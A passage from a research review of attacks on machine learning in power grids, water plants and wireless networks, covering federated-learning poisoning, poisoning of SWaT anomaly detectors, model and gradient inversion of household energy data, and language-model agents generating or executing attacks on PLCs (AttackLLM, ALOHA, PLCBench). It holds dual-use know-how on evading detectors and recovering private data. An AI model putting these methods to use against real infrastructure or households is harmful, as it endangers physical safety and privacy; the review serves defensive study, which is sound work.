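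Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured damage to mobile network service instead of lost accuracy in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*. They simulated one large base station and 20 small ones that save power by sleeping when traffic is light. Each small station has a model that chooses whether the station stays active, sleeps or sleeps deeply, and learns from the resulting throughput, lost packets and energy use. The stations train these models together through the large station, and a poisoned model puts a station to sleep when its users need it.

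Three of the 20 small stations were dishonest. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for them to attack.

| Attack | Fall in throughput | Fall in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards in about 5% of training records | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| GAN-generated model parameters | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Hand-designed training loss | 69.3% | 79.5% |

In the second attack, the GAN generates part of the model instead of training data. A dishonest station behaves normally at first and saves a copy of the shared model after each round. Once it has enough copies, it trains a GAN to imitate the parameters of the model's last layer, then feeds the generator a different kind of noise and submits the result.

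The third attack, which did about twice as much damage to throughput, uses no generative model. The dishonest stations train with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{harm}} + \omega\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{shared}} \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the station's parameters and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is small when its model prefers the worst available action. The second term keeps the parameters close to the shared model, so $\omega$ plays much the same role as $\alpha$ in pGAN. Zhang and colleagues attribute the GAN's weaker effect to its lack of any term for harm. It produces parameters that look normal and happen to disrupt the network. The comparison does not test a generator that pursues both aims, but it does show that imitation alone was a poor substitute for aiming at damage.

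Krum barely helped against the GAN attack. A defence run at each station restored throughput and energy efficiency to about 95% of their normal levels. Each station keeps its own model and uses its own data to compare that model's choices with the shared model's. If the choices differ too much, the station stops learning from the shared model until they agree again. The defence does not need to identify the dishonest participants, but each honest station needs enough good data of its own.

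### Grid models

The review *Data Poisoning* covers eight studies of poisoned grid models. Two concern load forecasters. In a 2019 study, Liang and colleagues altered past loads, past temperatures or both, and each change degraded the forecasts even with detectors in place. In a 2022 study, Qureshi and colleagues had dishonest participants send poisoned updates to a federated forecaster, and proposed a clustering method to find them. The other six studies targeted a system that sets energy prices, a model that predicts a power plant's output, a smart-meter anomaly detector, electricity-theft detectors, bad data detection, and a classifier of grid events.

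The review mentions no generative model in its account of these studies, and the one GAN it describes was used for evasion. Both forecaster studies also predate PCDM and PoiCGAN. The review argues that researchers neglect poisoning because they assume that training is secure. Yet it lists nine evasion studies and nearly the same number on poisoning, although it also finds that fewer of the poisoning papers offer new defences.

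### One water plant, two answers

Two studies by overlapping teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about poisoning an anomaly detector trained on SWaT data. In both, the attacker falsifies a sensor's reading before it reaches the PLC, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. In the concealment experiments of Erba and colleagues, by contrast, attackers could change the detector's input separately from the PLC's. The detector in both poisoning studies is an autoencoder that retrains regularly, using only data that raised no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

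To succeed, poison must raise no alarm itself, and the retrained detector must accept the planned attack while still accepting normal operation. Both studies used the same two methods to look for such poison. Interpolation moves from normal readings towards the attack's readings in the largest steps that the detector tolerates. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the detector's training to calculate how a change in the poison would alter the final parameters, and adjusts the poison accordingly.

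In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to hide ten of the dataset's staged attacks from a detector by poisoning its training data. Most of the attacks set a sensor too far outside its normal range for poisoning to work, so the researchers made them smaller. Even then, only four of the ten got past the detector, and one of those was so small that it needed no poison. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the other. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of physical processes are hard to poison.

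In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) poisoned the detector for all seven attacks they tried.

| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | Recordings of staged attacks, reduced in size | Normal recordings, altered in the same way as in the staged attacks |
| Signals in the detector | Two, then four | Three or four |
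| Retraining | On the poison and a short stretch of normal data | First on all the normal data, then on the new poison and the latest normal data |
| Attacks hidden | Four of ten at first, none after changes to the detector | All seven when the detector examined two time steps at once |

The poisoning methods barely changed, so the difference probably comes from the rest of the set-up. The recordings of staged attacks do not include the true values of the falsified sensors, so the poisoned data in the first study had to start from the attack readings. In the follow-up, the true values were available, as they would be to a real attacker, and no false reading differed from the true value by more than the width of the sensor's normal range. The follow-up's detector also had a new output layer, and it raised an alarm only if every error in a short window exceeded the threshold. An attack could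 therefore escape detection if its error dipped below the threshold often enough. Because all of this changed at once, the results of the two papers do not show which change mattered most.

The follow-up shows that the first study's remedies can fail. Attacks 33 and 36, which falsify the level in the first tank, succeeded against a detector using the same four signals that had previously blocked them. Attack 31 succeeded at the lower threshold of 0.1, but only by interpolation.

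Tests on artificial wave signals also contradict the first study's idea of a natural limit. With a threshold of 0.2 and a detector that examined the whole signal at once, Kravchik and Shabtai could hide false readings that differed from the true ones by at most 0.4. Kravchik and colleagues reached 0.9 with the same threshold, on signals half as large. An autoencoder's output depends on its input, so it can learn to rebuild both normal and false readings. One would expect a limit of 0.4 if the detector instead learned a single expected value for each moment, because no value is within 0.2 of two readings more than 0.4 apart.

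The SWaT detector was harder to poison when it examined longer sequences. At 30 time steps, interpolation still hid six of the seven attacks and back-gradient optimisation hid four, but attack 31 needed 39 poison samples. The detector retrained after each attempt, so at one retraining a day this would take more than five weeks, and in that time the plant might change or an operator might notice the drift. Lower thresholds also made poisoning harder. At the default of 0.2, two of the attacks needed only one or two poison samples whatever the sequence length. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be lowered to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this dataset.

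Both studies used recorded data, so they left out the practical difficulty that the PLC also receives the poisoned readings and would act on them. The tank would then behave differently from the recording.

Neither study used a learned generator, but generated poison would have to meet the same three conditions. The first study's failures do not rule out generated poison, since the follow-up found poison with much the same methods. A generator would also need to beat interpolation, a series of simple steps from normal readings to false ones, which did at least as well overall as back-gradient optimisation on the SWaT data. It might have an advantage if the attacker does not know the detector's parameters, as the learned generator of Erba and colleagues did in evasion. It would still need some way to predict which changes the detector will accept as normal at its next retraining.

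## Experiments on recovering training data from a model

A household's half-hourly electricity readings show when people get up, go out and go to bed. *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy* (Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier studies that inferred employment status, the presence of children and the types of appliance from such readings. Hospital models are trained on patients' scans, and a plant's models are trained on readings that reveal how it operates. Restricting access to such data is not enough to protect it if an attacker can use model inversion to recover it from the trained model.

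*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between attacks that recover individual records, those that recover a typical member of a class, and those that recover the overall distribution of the data. The difference matters greatly for privacy. In face recognition each class is a person, so a typical member is a picture of that person, whereas in a model that classifies diseases it is only a picture of the disease.

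### Confining the search to realistic images

The simplest way to invert an image classifier is to start with arbitrary pixels and adjust them until the model assigns them to a chosen class with high confidence. On deep networks this usually produces meaningless patterns. Zhang, Jia and colleagues avoided this in *The Secret Revealer* (2019) by searching only among images that a GAN could produce.

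They trained the GAN on public photographs of people who were not in the private training set, so it learned only what faces look like in general. They also rewarded the generator when different codes led to images that the target model could tell apart, because a search among near-identical images would reveal nothing. An optimiser then looked for the code

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \big[-D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C_y(G(z))\big]$$

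where $G(z)$ is the generated image, $D$ the discriminator's score for realism, and $C_y$ the probability that the target model assigns to person $y$. The weight $\lambda$ was 100. The optimiser took 1,500 steps from each of five random starting codes, and the attacker kept the image with the highest probability. The search follows the target model's gradients, so the attack is white-box.

The target models had learned to recognise 1,000 celebrities from 30,000 photographs. To score the attack, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the same people. It recognised the right person in 28% to 46% of the reconstructions, depending on the target model, but in none of the images from a search over raw pixels or from a GAN that ignored the target model. When the attacker also had a photograph with the middle of the face blanked out, the rate rose to about 80%, compared with 34% for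 a GAN that filled the gap using public data alone.

The team also attacked a network trained on 10,000 chest X-rays with seven disease labels. The scoring classifier assigned 71% of the reconstructions to the right label, compared with 14% for the older method, which is about the rate expected from guessing. This experiment comes closest to a hospital's situation, but the attack recovered features of a disease and did not identify any patient's scan.

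An attacker needs public data that resembles the private data, though not very much of it. Cutting the number of people in the public set to a tenth lowered the face attack's accuracy by at most seven percentage points. Switching to a different collection of photographs lowered it by 21 to 30 points, although cropping and aligning the faces recovered much of the loss. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2024) likewise concludes that a generator helps only to the extent that its output matches the private data. Public data on household demand exists, but few outsiders would have readings from a plant like the one they want to attack, apart from those for test plants such as SWaT.

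### Predictive power and exposure

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model's predictive power and its exposure to inversion go together. Split each input into a sensitive part $x_s$ and a part $x_r$ that the attacker already knows. The predictive power of the sensitive part for class $y$ is

$$U_f = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x_s, x_r) - \log p_f(y \mid x_r)\big]$$

where the average runs over the true sensitive features of that class. It measures how much more probability the model gives the right class when it has the sensitive part. The theorem compares two models. If one has at least as much predictive power as the other for every class, the best possible attack on it gets at least as close to the true distribution of the sensitive features.

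Bayes' rule shows why:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_s \mid y, x_r)\,\|\,p_f(x_s \mid y, x_r)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_s \mid y, x_r)\,\|\,p(x_s \mid x_r)\big) - U_f$$

The left side is the attacker's remaining error, and the first term on the right is the error of someone who has only public data. Predictive power, $U_f$, is the difference between the two. Suppose half the population wears glasses and one person in the training set always does. If the model ignores glasses, $U_f$ is zero and the attacker can only guess. If the model gives that person's name a probability of 2% for faces with glasses and zero for faces without, $U_f$ is $\log 2$ and the attacker learns for certain that the person wears glasses.

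The proof assumes that the attacker has a good estimate of how the sensitive features vary in the general population, and that the search finds the best answer. It concerns what a class looks like, so it does not show that anyone can extract a particular record. A higher score on a test set also does not guarantee more predictive power for every class. In the face experiments, though, the attack generally did better on models with more predictive power.

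Differential privacy did little to stop the attack. This standard technique adds noise during training to limit any single record's influence on the model. In tests on handwritten digits, the attack still recovered more than the GAN alone could, and stronger protection sometimes helped the attacker. Differential privacy hides whether a particular record was in the training data, whereas the attack exploits what the records of a class have in common.

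### Household demand from shared updates

European privacy law restricts the central collection of household energy data, which makes federated learning attractive for forecasting demand. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this data a server could reconstruct from the households' model updates. They knew of no earlier study that had tried this on time series.

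The server in the experiments runs the training as specified. It has the forecaster's design, parameters and training settings, and receives each household's update. It also has other readings from the same dataset as the victims' readings, which favours the attacker.

Each update is a gradient, calculated from one household's data. The attacker guesses a day of past demand and the following day that the model had to predict, works out the gradient that this guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match:

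$$\min_{\tilde s}\; \lVert g(\tilde s) - g(s) \rVert_1 + R(\tilde s)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the update from the true readings $s$. $R$ penalises a guess when its two days differ, when it strays from a straight-line trend, and when it leaves the range predicted by a separate network. That network was trained on the auxiliary readings to predict upper and lower bounds on demand from an update. It is neither a GAN nor a diffusion model, and it does not generate complete curves.

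When an update comes from a single training example, algebra can replace part of the search. The forecaster's last layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$ and adds $b$. With a squared-error loss over $N$ readings, the gradients are

$$\nabla b = \tfrac{2}{N}(Wx + b - y), \qquad \nabla W = \nabla b\, x^\top$$

Dividing a row of $\nabla W$ by the matching entry of $\nabla b$ gives $x$, and the first equation then gives the true readings $y$. For example, suppose there is a single reading, with $W=2$ and $b=0$. If the gradients are 0.1 for $W$ and 0.2 for $b$, then $x = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, so the forecast was 1 and the true reading was 0.9.

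Meijer and colleagues tested their method on three sets of electricity readings and one set of air quality readings, and compared it with four earlier attacks. Their error measure, sMAPE, divides the gap between each reconstructed reading and the true one by the average of the two. It ranges from 0 to 2, and a value of 0.2 means the reconstructed readings are typically off by about a fifth. The table shows the errors for London smart meters when each update covered one example.

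| Forecaster | Past day, best earlier attack | Past day, TS-Inverse | Next day, best earlier attack | Next day, TS-Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.027 | under 0.0001 | 0.006 | under 0.0001 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.743 | 0.194 | 1.079 | 0.106 |

Older methods already worked well against the fully connected network, so the new attack's extra precision there has no practical importance. The gain matters for the temporal convolutional network, which randomly switches off some of its units during training and is harder to invert. The attack was least effective against recurrent networks, and when the whole forecaster was recurrent, it recovered little more than the trend.

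The attack also weakens when an update covers several examples. With four examples and no penalty term, the error for the temporal convolutional network on the London readings rose from 0.21 to 0.78 for the past day and from almost zero to 0.54 for the next day. With four examples from another electricity dataset, the penalties cut the error for the past day from about 0.5 to 0.12.

Adding noise to the updates raised the new method's error on a fully connected network to 0.59 for the past day and 1.18 for the next day. With the noise added, one of the earlier attacks had errors of only about 0.22 and 0.23. That attack trains a network to convert updates directly into data, and Meijer and colleagues suspect the network learned to remove the noise because its training updates were noisy too. A defence that works against the most precise attack may therefore fail against a less precise one.

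### Generators for sharper reconstructions

An attacker who has model updates can also use a generator $G$ to search for a code $z$ such that $G(z)$ would produce an update close to the real one. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), GANs and diffusion models improve the reconstructions and make the attacks work at larger scale.

In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the results of an existing attack without changing its search. They ran the attack on public images to get 106,008 pairs of noisy reconstructions and originals. They then trained a diffusion model and a simpler network on these pairs to remove that kind of noise, and blended the two outputs.

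Carletti and colleagues then tested the method on updates that each covered 4 to 256 photographs. With 256 photographs, the distance from the originals fell from 0.60 to 0.44 on DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgement. A pixel-by-pixel measure also improved, but an older perceptual measure got worse. They trust DreamSim because it matches what they saw in the images. Because a denoiser can invent plausible detail, the improvement in pixel accuracy is useful extra evidence that the cleaned images are closer to the originals.

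In *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, Chen and Liu (2025) assume that the attacker is an intruder who has taken over one participant's connection, rather than the server. The intruder feeds in known data, records the resulting updates and trains a generative network on the pairs. The network's layers follow, in reverse order, the steps that calculate the shared model's gradients. The intruder can then apply the trained network to other participants' updates without knowing the shared model's parameters.

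Some of the strongest results need no generative model. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) solved equations to recover 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, exactly and with their labels. Their attacker only observed training and did not interfere with it. A hospital that relies on large batches to hide individual scans may therefore not be safe.

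### What a household's forecaster reveals

Aly and colleagues gave their attacker much less access. The target is a forecasting model trained on one household's readings. A service might use such a model to spot a faulty appliance. The attacker can only send it inputs and read its forecasts, and knows the model's general type but not its parameters or settings.

The data came from 4,233 Irish households, with half-hourly readings over an average of 536 days and answers to a survey. The attacker had the readings and answers of 80% of the households and trained a forecaster for each household. The attacker started each forecaster with random numbers, then repeatedly fed it its own predictions until it produced a characteristic pattern. A second model learned to link these patterns to the survey answers. The researchers then tried the attack on forecasters for the other 20%.

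The results use AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a household with some property above one without it. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | From the forecaster | From the raw readings |
|---|---|---|
| One person living alone | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| Children in the home | 76.7% | 82.5% |
| Main earner retired | 74.1% | 84.2% |
| Desktop computer | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Average of eight properties | 71.4% | 77.1% |

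The attack uses the forecaster's own repeated predictions as a rough sketch of the household. It uses no GAN or other separate generator, and it does not try to reconstruct the readings. Aly and colleagues chose a forecaster smaller than the average household's data, so it could not have stored all of it.

According to the abstract, the forecaster revealed nearly as much as the data, with a gap as low as 1%. The 1% gap was for desktop computers, while the gap for retirement was ten points. The attacker also benefited from having a large sample from the same survey. A forecaster trained on a whole district would presumably reveal less about any one home, but the experiment did not test this.

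### Successes that resemble nobody

Most later studies of model inversion followed Zhang and colleagues in using a second classifier, trained on the same private data, to check whether each reconstruction shows the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that this scoring method counts many failures as successes.

An inversion attack searches for an image that the target model scores highly. An image can score highly because it resembles the target person or because it contains patterns that the model wrongly associates with that person. In the second case, the image is an adversarial example, much like the inputs that evade a detector. Such patterns often fool other models trained on similar data for the same task, so they may also fool the separate classifier used to score the attack's results.

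To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not resemble their targets. Three scoring classifiers still accepted 74%, 89% and 98% of them. The classifiers accepted less than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people, each paired with a random name, so poor resemblance alone can't explain the errors.

The researchers then rescored 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. They showed Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images, each reconstruction next to four real photographs and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini had answered yes for 94% of the pairs that showed the same person and 4% of those that didn't. The table shows five of the combinations, all of which use a generator to attack face recognition. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

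| Attack | Public images behind the generator | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini | False-positive rate | Share of successes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Online portraits | 91% | 28% | 90% | 71% |
| IFGMI | Online portraits | 96% | 34% | 95% | 65% |
| IFGMI | Faces in artworks | 73% | 2% | 72% | 98% |
| PLGMI | Celebrities | 99% | 74% | 99% | 26% |
| KEDMI | Online portraits | 42% | 38% | 41% | 60% |

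The false-positive rate can be misleading because it is the share of *non-resembling* images that the classifier accepted. PLGMI has the highest rate in the table, but most of its reconstructions did resemble the person, and only about a quarter of its successes were false. The two overall scores for KEDMI nearly agree only because the classifier also rejected 56% of the good reconstructions. The 2% for artworks is below Gemini's error rate on real photographs, so that attack may not have worked at all.

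By the new measure, the success rate stayed below 80% in all 27 combinations, although several studies had reported more than 90%. The five attacks that Ho and colleagues rescored did not include the original one by Zhang and colleagues, and none of the images were medical. However, the 71% for chest X-rays comes from the same kind of scoring as the earlier studies used, so there is the same reason to doubt it.

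### A check for load curves

Researchers who reconstruct electricity demand can compare the result directly with the true readings, so they do not have to rely on a second classifier that could be fooled. However, most homes use little electricity at night and more in the evening, so a reconstruction can come fairly close to the true readings without containing anything specific to the household.

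*Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) argues that studies should report both true-positive and false-positive reconstruction rates, and compares its attack with random draws from the general data distribution. For load curves, a researcher could choose a tolerance, such as an sMAPE of 0.2, and count how often the reconstruction falls within it for the right household. Repeating the count with other households' curves for the same date would give a false-positive rate. If the reconstruction matched the right household 35% of the time and a random other household 30% of the time, the update would have revealed very little. A stricter test would be to pick out the right household from a hundred candidates.

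The errors of 0.1 to 0.8 need this check, but the tiny errors of TS-Inverse on the simpler networks do not, because no typical curve would match every reading of a particular home so closely. Meijer and colleagues compared their method only with other attacks that use the updates, and their penalty term pushes every reconstruction towards a regular daily pattern. The penalty would lower the error for a household with regular habits even if the household's update revealed nothing. The household properties inferred by Aly and colleagues are easier to trust, because the survey answers provide an independent check and the AUC already accounts for false positives.

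### Hiding appliances behind a battery

*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) recommends that a classifier return only its chosen label, not probabilities. But Zhou and colleagues report that attacks using labels alone are feasible. The defense also doesn't suit forecasting models, which have to return numbers to be useful. A more thorough approach is to change the readings before any model learns from them.

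*Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) uses a home battery to try to hide which appliances are running from anyone who has the meter readings. The battery charges or discharges in patterns copied from ten real appliance recordings, so the meter seems to register an appliance that isn't there. Unlike the false readings used to steal electricity, these readings are correct because they include the power the battery actually draws or supplies.

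A controller learned by trial and error when to play each pattern. Its reward came from a network trained to reproduce normal household readings. The reward rose as the disguised readings made the network's output less like the true readings. Zhang and Mustafa then tested the controller against six appliance-detection methods not used in its training.

| Defence, on British household data | Increase in error of estimated appliance power | Fall in F1 score for detecting appliances |
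|---|---|---|
| Random battery use | 19% | 7% |
| Best earlier learned method | 94% | 73% |
| Appliance patterns | 107% | 79% |

On American data, the error rose by 166% and the F1 score fell by 80%. But each of these results appears to describe a single day in a single house. On other days and in other houses, F1 fell by between 32% and 94%. The main tests also assumed an 8 kWh battery. With a 4 kWh battery, F1 fell by 42% on the British data.

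All six detection methods were trained on undisguised readings. An attacker who collected disguised readings could retrain the methods on them, and Zhang and Mustafa name such adaptive attackers as a priority for future work. They did not test model inversion either. Inverting a forecasting model trained on disguised readings could reveal at most the disguised curve, but that curve might still show whether someone lives alone or has children. The false appliances might also make the model's forecasts worse.

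## Attack scenarios from language models, tried on test plants

Most of the generators described so far produce data, but a language model can produce a whole attack scenario, including its goal and expected physical effect. For a tank overflow, the data would be a table of sensor readings over time. The scenario might be to report a falsely low water level, so that the controller keeps the inlet open, and to keep the outlet pump off until the tank spills.

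Researchers can test an attack scenario by carrying it out on a test plant and checking whether a tank overflows. If it does, the plant is vulnerable. The result is evidence about an AI system only if a learned detector was running during the test and someone counted its alarms. Most studies of generated scenarios did not include a learned detector.

### Patterns mined from staged attacks

The baseline for this work uses no language model. Umer and Jilani (2021), in *Attack Rules*, applied association rule mining, a technique that shops use to find products that customers buy together. Their data came from the staged attacks on the SWaT water-treatment plant. They reduced 15 of its 51 sensors and actuators to two states each, such as open or closed, and searched for rules of the form "when $X$, then $Y$". Two measures decide which rules to keep:

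$$S(I) = \frac{\text{rows that contain } I}{\text{all rows}}, \qquad C(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{S(X \cup Y)}{S(X)}$$

The support $S$ is the share of the recording in which a combination of states occurs, and the confidence $C$ is how often $Y$ accompanies $X$. Umer and Jilani required a support of 0.7% and a confidence of 100%, then removed every rule that they had also mined from normal operation. This left 329,069 attack patterns, compared with 36 attacks designed by experts.

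The two numbers count different things. A single state of 15 devices satisfies $15 \times (2^{14}-1) = 245{,}745$ rules with one device on the right-hand side, because any device can be $Y$ and any combination of the others can be $X$. One long-lasting state during one staged attack could therefore supply a large share of the patterns. Patterns involving eight devices were the most numerous, and the researchers later called eight the optimal number for maximising attack scenarios. The same peak would be expected from simple counting, since the number of possible rules with $k$ of the 15 devices is largest at $k=8$.

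Four years later, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues tried some of the patterns on the plant (*Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, 2025). They started with 835,020 patterns and discarded those that always held in normal operation, which left 117,960. Patterns that held only some of the time in normal operation could pass this filter, and 3,026 of them appeared in the normal recordings.

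The team then launched 24 patterns on SWaT. Nineteen (79%) disturbed the process, two had no visible effect, and three described what the plant was already doing. The 24 make up 0.02% of the collection, and even if they had been chosen purely at random, the true success rate could lie between about 60% and 91%. The selection was not purely random because the team wanted a variety of lengths. Fourteen of the 24 had only four conditions, while most patterns in the collection are longer.

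The team kept each attack to between two and seven minutes to avoid a major fault, so most of the effects were early signs of trouble, such as a tank filling towards overflow or a wrong chemical dose. At least four of the 19 made the same tank fill, and one only started a pump that soon stopped. For eight of the 24, the team first had to set other valves or pumps, in some cases because the plant's safety interlocks would have blocked the attack. A mined pattern lists states but not the steps to reach them, so people had to supply those steps.

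None of the attacks targeted an AI system. Umer and colleagues suggest using the patterns to test and build detectors, but they did not count any detector's alarms during the live attacks.

### AttackLLM

*AttackLLM* (Ahmed, 2025) used two language models, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek-V3, to generate attacks on the SWaT test plant from its recorded data and design documents. One agent inferred rules of normal operation from the data, such as "the inlet valve opens when the tank is low". A second agent inferred rules from the documents, and a third checked both sets against the recordings. The first two agents then proposed attacks that would break the rules. Each attack included a target, a false value or forced state, and an expected effect.

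Of seven rules that Ahmed lists for the first stage of the plant, three failed the check because the recordings contained no example of the situation, such as a dangerously low tank. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) object in *GridStratLLM* that checking rules this way can reject correct ones. Rules about emergencies rarely apply in normal operation, so the check is most likely to reject the rules that matter most for safety.

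The models generated 159 attacks across all six stages, and Ahmed counted 120 as valid. For the first stage, the models reproduced nine of the experts' ten attacks and added 20 new ones. The experts' attacks had been public since 2017, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

Ahmed judged validity by comparing the output with the data, the design documents, the experts' attacks and the other model's proposals. None of the attacks ran on the plant, and the paper gives no criterion that separates the 120 from the other 39. Some proposals are specific, while others, such as damaging components or flooding the network with traffic, are broad categories of attack. At least one contains an obvious error that a trial on the plant would have exposed at once. Copilot proposed faking a high water level with an example value of 140, but the tank's normal range is 250 to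 1,000 millimetres, so the controller would have registered a nearly empty tank.

AttackLLM also states that slow drifts and brief, irregular disruptions evade conventional detection. This is plausible, since Erba and Tippenhauer found that several published detectors missed far cruder forgeries, but Ahmed did not run a detector to test the claim.

### From descriptions to working code

An attack scenario has to be turned into code before it can run automatically. *AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids* (Sen, Pohl and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three small open language models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, could write attack steps for Caldera, an open-source program that runs rehearsed attacks for defenders. The models ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card and were given Caldera's existing steps for reference. They produced fragments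 that still needed manual work.

Sen and colleagues used predefined steps for their main experiment, which compared attacks on a simulated grid with the same attacks in a physical laboratory. When the attack cut communications, both grids went out of balance, and the number of control messages fell by almost half in both. The background traffic differed more. About half of the laboratory's normal traffic came from remote logins that staff used to start equipment by hand, and the simulation had no such logins. The experiment did not target an AI system, although the team wanted the data for testing intrusion detectors.

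Two years later, Cook, Stoica and colleagues tested larger models on a similar task in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2026). According to Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, they asked five models for scripts that carry out known types of attack on PLCs from three manufacturers. They gave the models three levels of detail about the target and judged the scripts by running them against live controllers. They concluded that general-purpose models can supply part of the expertise that such attacks used to require. None of the targets was an AI system.

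Software libraries for PLCs are often specific to one manufacturer, and a model asked to attack one company's controller may use another company's library. Rashid and colleagues checked 883 of the scripts for this mistake, without running them, and found it in 180 (20.4%). The figure was 14.2% on a stricter count that left out scripts naming several manufacturers and counted a mismatch only if the script used the wrong library to communicate.

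In a smaller, balanced sample, 96.6% of the mismatched scripts used libraries and functions that exist, so a reviewer who checked only for invented names would have passed them. A mismatch suggests that a script will fail but doesn't prove it, because a gateway might translate between the two systems or a library might have an undocumented mode. Still, a generated attack can look correct when read and have no effect on the equipment, which is the same gap that Pierazzi and colleagues described between feature space and problem space.

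### Re-enacting documented attacks

Defenders often want to replay an attack that has hit someone else. They usually rebuild every step by hand from a written report, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. In *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes its faster system, ALOHA, which connects Anthropic's language model Claude to Caldera. A defender describes the attack in plain language, and ALOHA generates the steps, runs them in an isolated copy of the target and fixes its own errors. The defenders then change the protections and run the attack again.

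PNNL tested ALOHA on a simulated water-treatment plant that it manages for CISA, using an attack with more than 100 steps. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that the test took place in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is no longer one of the company's leading models. Both accounts report three hours instead of weeks, but PNNL describes this as the time needed to defend against the attack, and Anthropic as the time needed to reconstruct it. The figure of several weeks is PNNL's estimate, not a measurement of a human team on the same task. Neither organisation names the attack or reports how many runs succeeded, and both have an interest in a good result.

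ALOHA is arguably more realistic than mined patterns or attacks that a model proposes from design documents. If the report it works from describes a recorded attack, the goal and the order of steps come from real adversaries. The model still has to fill in whatever the report leaves out. In one run, a tool the researchers had built to bypass a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to a different known technique. Such improvisation helps defenders find more weaknesses, but it makes the run a less faithful copy of the original attack.

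The published accounts mention no learned detector in the simulated plant. ALOHA's cycle of attack, repair and renewed attack would be well suited to testing such a detector, since researchers could run the same attack before and after each retraining.

### From controller access to lasting damage

A controller may accept a command that does no harm to the process. The control program may overwrite the command a moment later, or the process may drift back to normal. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between getting a command accepted and harming the process, using four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers. Each PLC controlled a simulated process in real time: a single tank, a heater, a heated mixing vessel or four linked tanks.

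An AI agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal, some live readings and general programming tools. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values affected the process. It had up to 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, it had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds. The evaluation relied on the simulator's records rather than the agent's account. The team had checked that each process stayed out of the harmful state for an hour if nobody interfered, and that a script with full knowledge could reach that state.

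Five models each made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of controller and process. Of the 240 attempts, 75 (31%) achieved the lasting effect.

| Model | Successful runs, of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, of 16 | Combinations with three successes, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
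| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Most failures came at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never read any valid data from the controller. Nearly all of these failures were due to two of the four controllers, whose communication protocols caused the weaker models great difficulty. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that affected the process but could not produce the lasting effect. The four linked tanks were the hardest process because the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another within a narrow range.

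Zhou and colleagues then reduced each of these obstacles in turn. When they replaced the four controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value, and half achieved the lasting effect. In a separate test on two of the physical controllers, they gave the agents more detailed readings from the process. The success rate among runs that changed a relevant value rose from 44% to 64%. The researchers therefore advise operators not to let everyone who can see detailed readings change settings, and warn against relying on obscure protocols for protection.

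The overall success rate of 31% does not predict how often a real intrusion would cause damage, because the agents started with access to the controller and no operator was there to intervene. The control programs also did not prevent all harm. In the single-tank process, the harmful range began at 85% full, but the automatic protection acted only at 90%. But the team counted refusals as failures, so the scores may understate what some models can do.

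In PLCBench, the attacker uses AI to target a conventional controller. Zhou and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest anomaly detection as one possibility. It might help in cases like 40 of their runs, where the process was abnormal for at least five seconds but never stayed in the harmful state for the full 30 seconds.

### The October 2026 report on utilities

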